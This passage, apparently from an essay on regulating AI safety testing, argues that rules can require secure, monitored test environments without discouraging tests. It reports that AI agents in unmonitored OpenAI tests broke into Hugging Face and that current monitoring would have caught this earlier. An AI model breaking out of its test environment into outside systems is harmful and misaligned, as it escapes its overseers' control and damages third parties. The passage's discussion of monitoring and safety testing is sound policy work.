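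The argument from safety research deserves more weight. Developers have to test what a model can do without its usual safeguards, or they will underestimate the danger. If every failed test could bring a fine, companies might test less or report less of what they find. But a rule could require secure test environments and monitoring without discouraging the tests. Before July, OpenAI monitored much of its frontier training but not the tests in which the attack began. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
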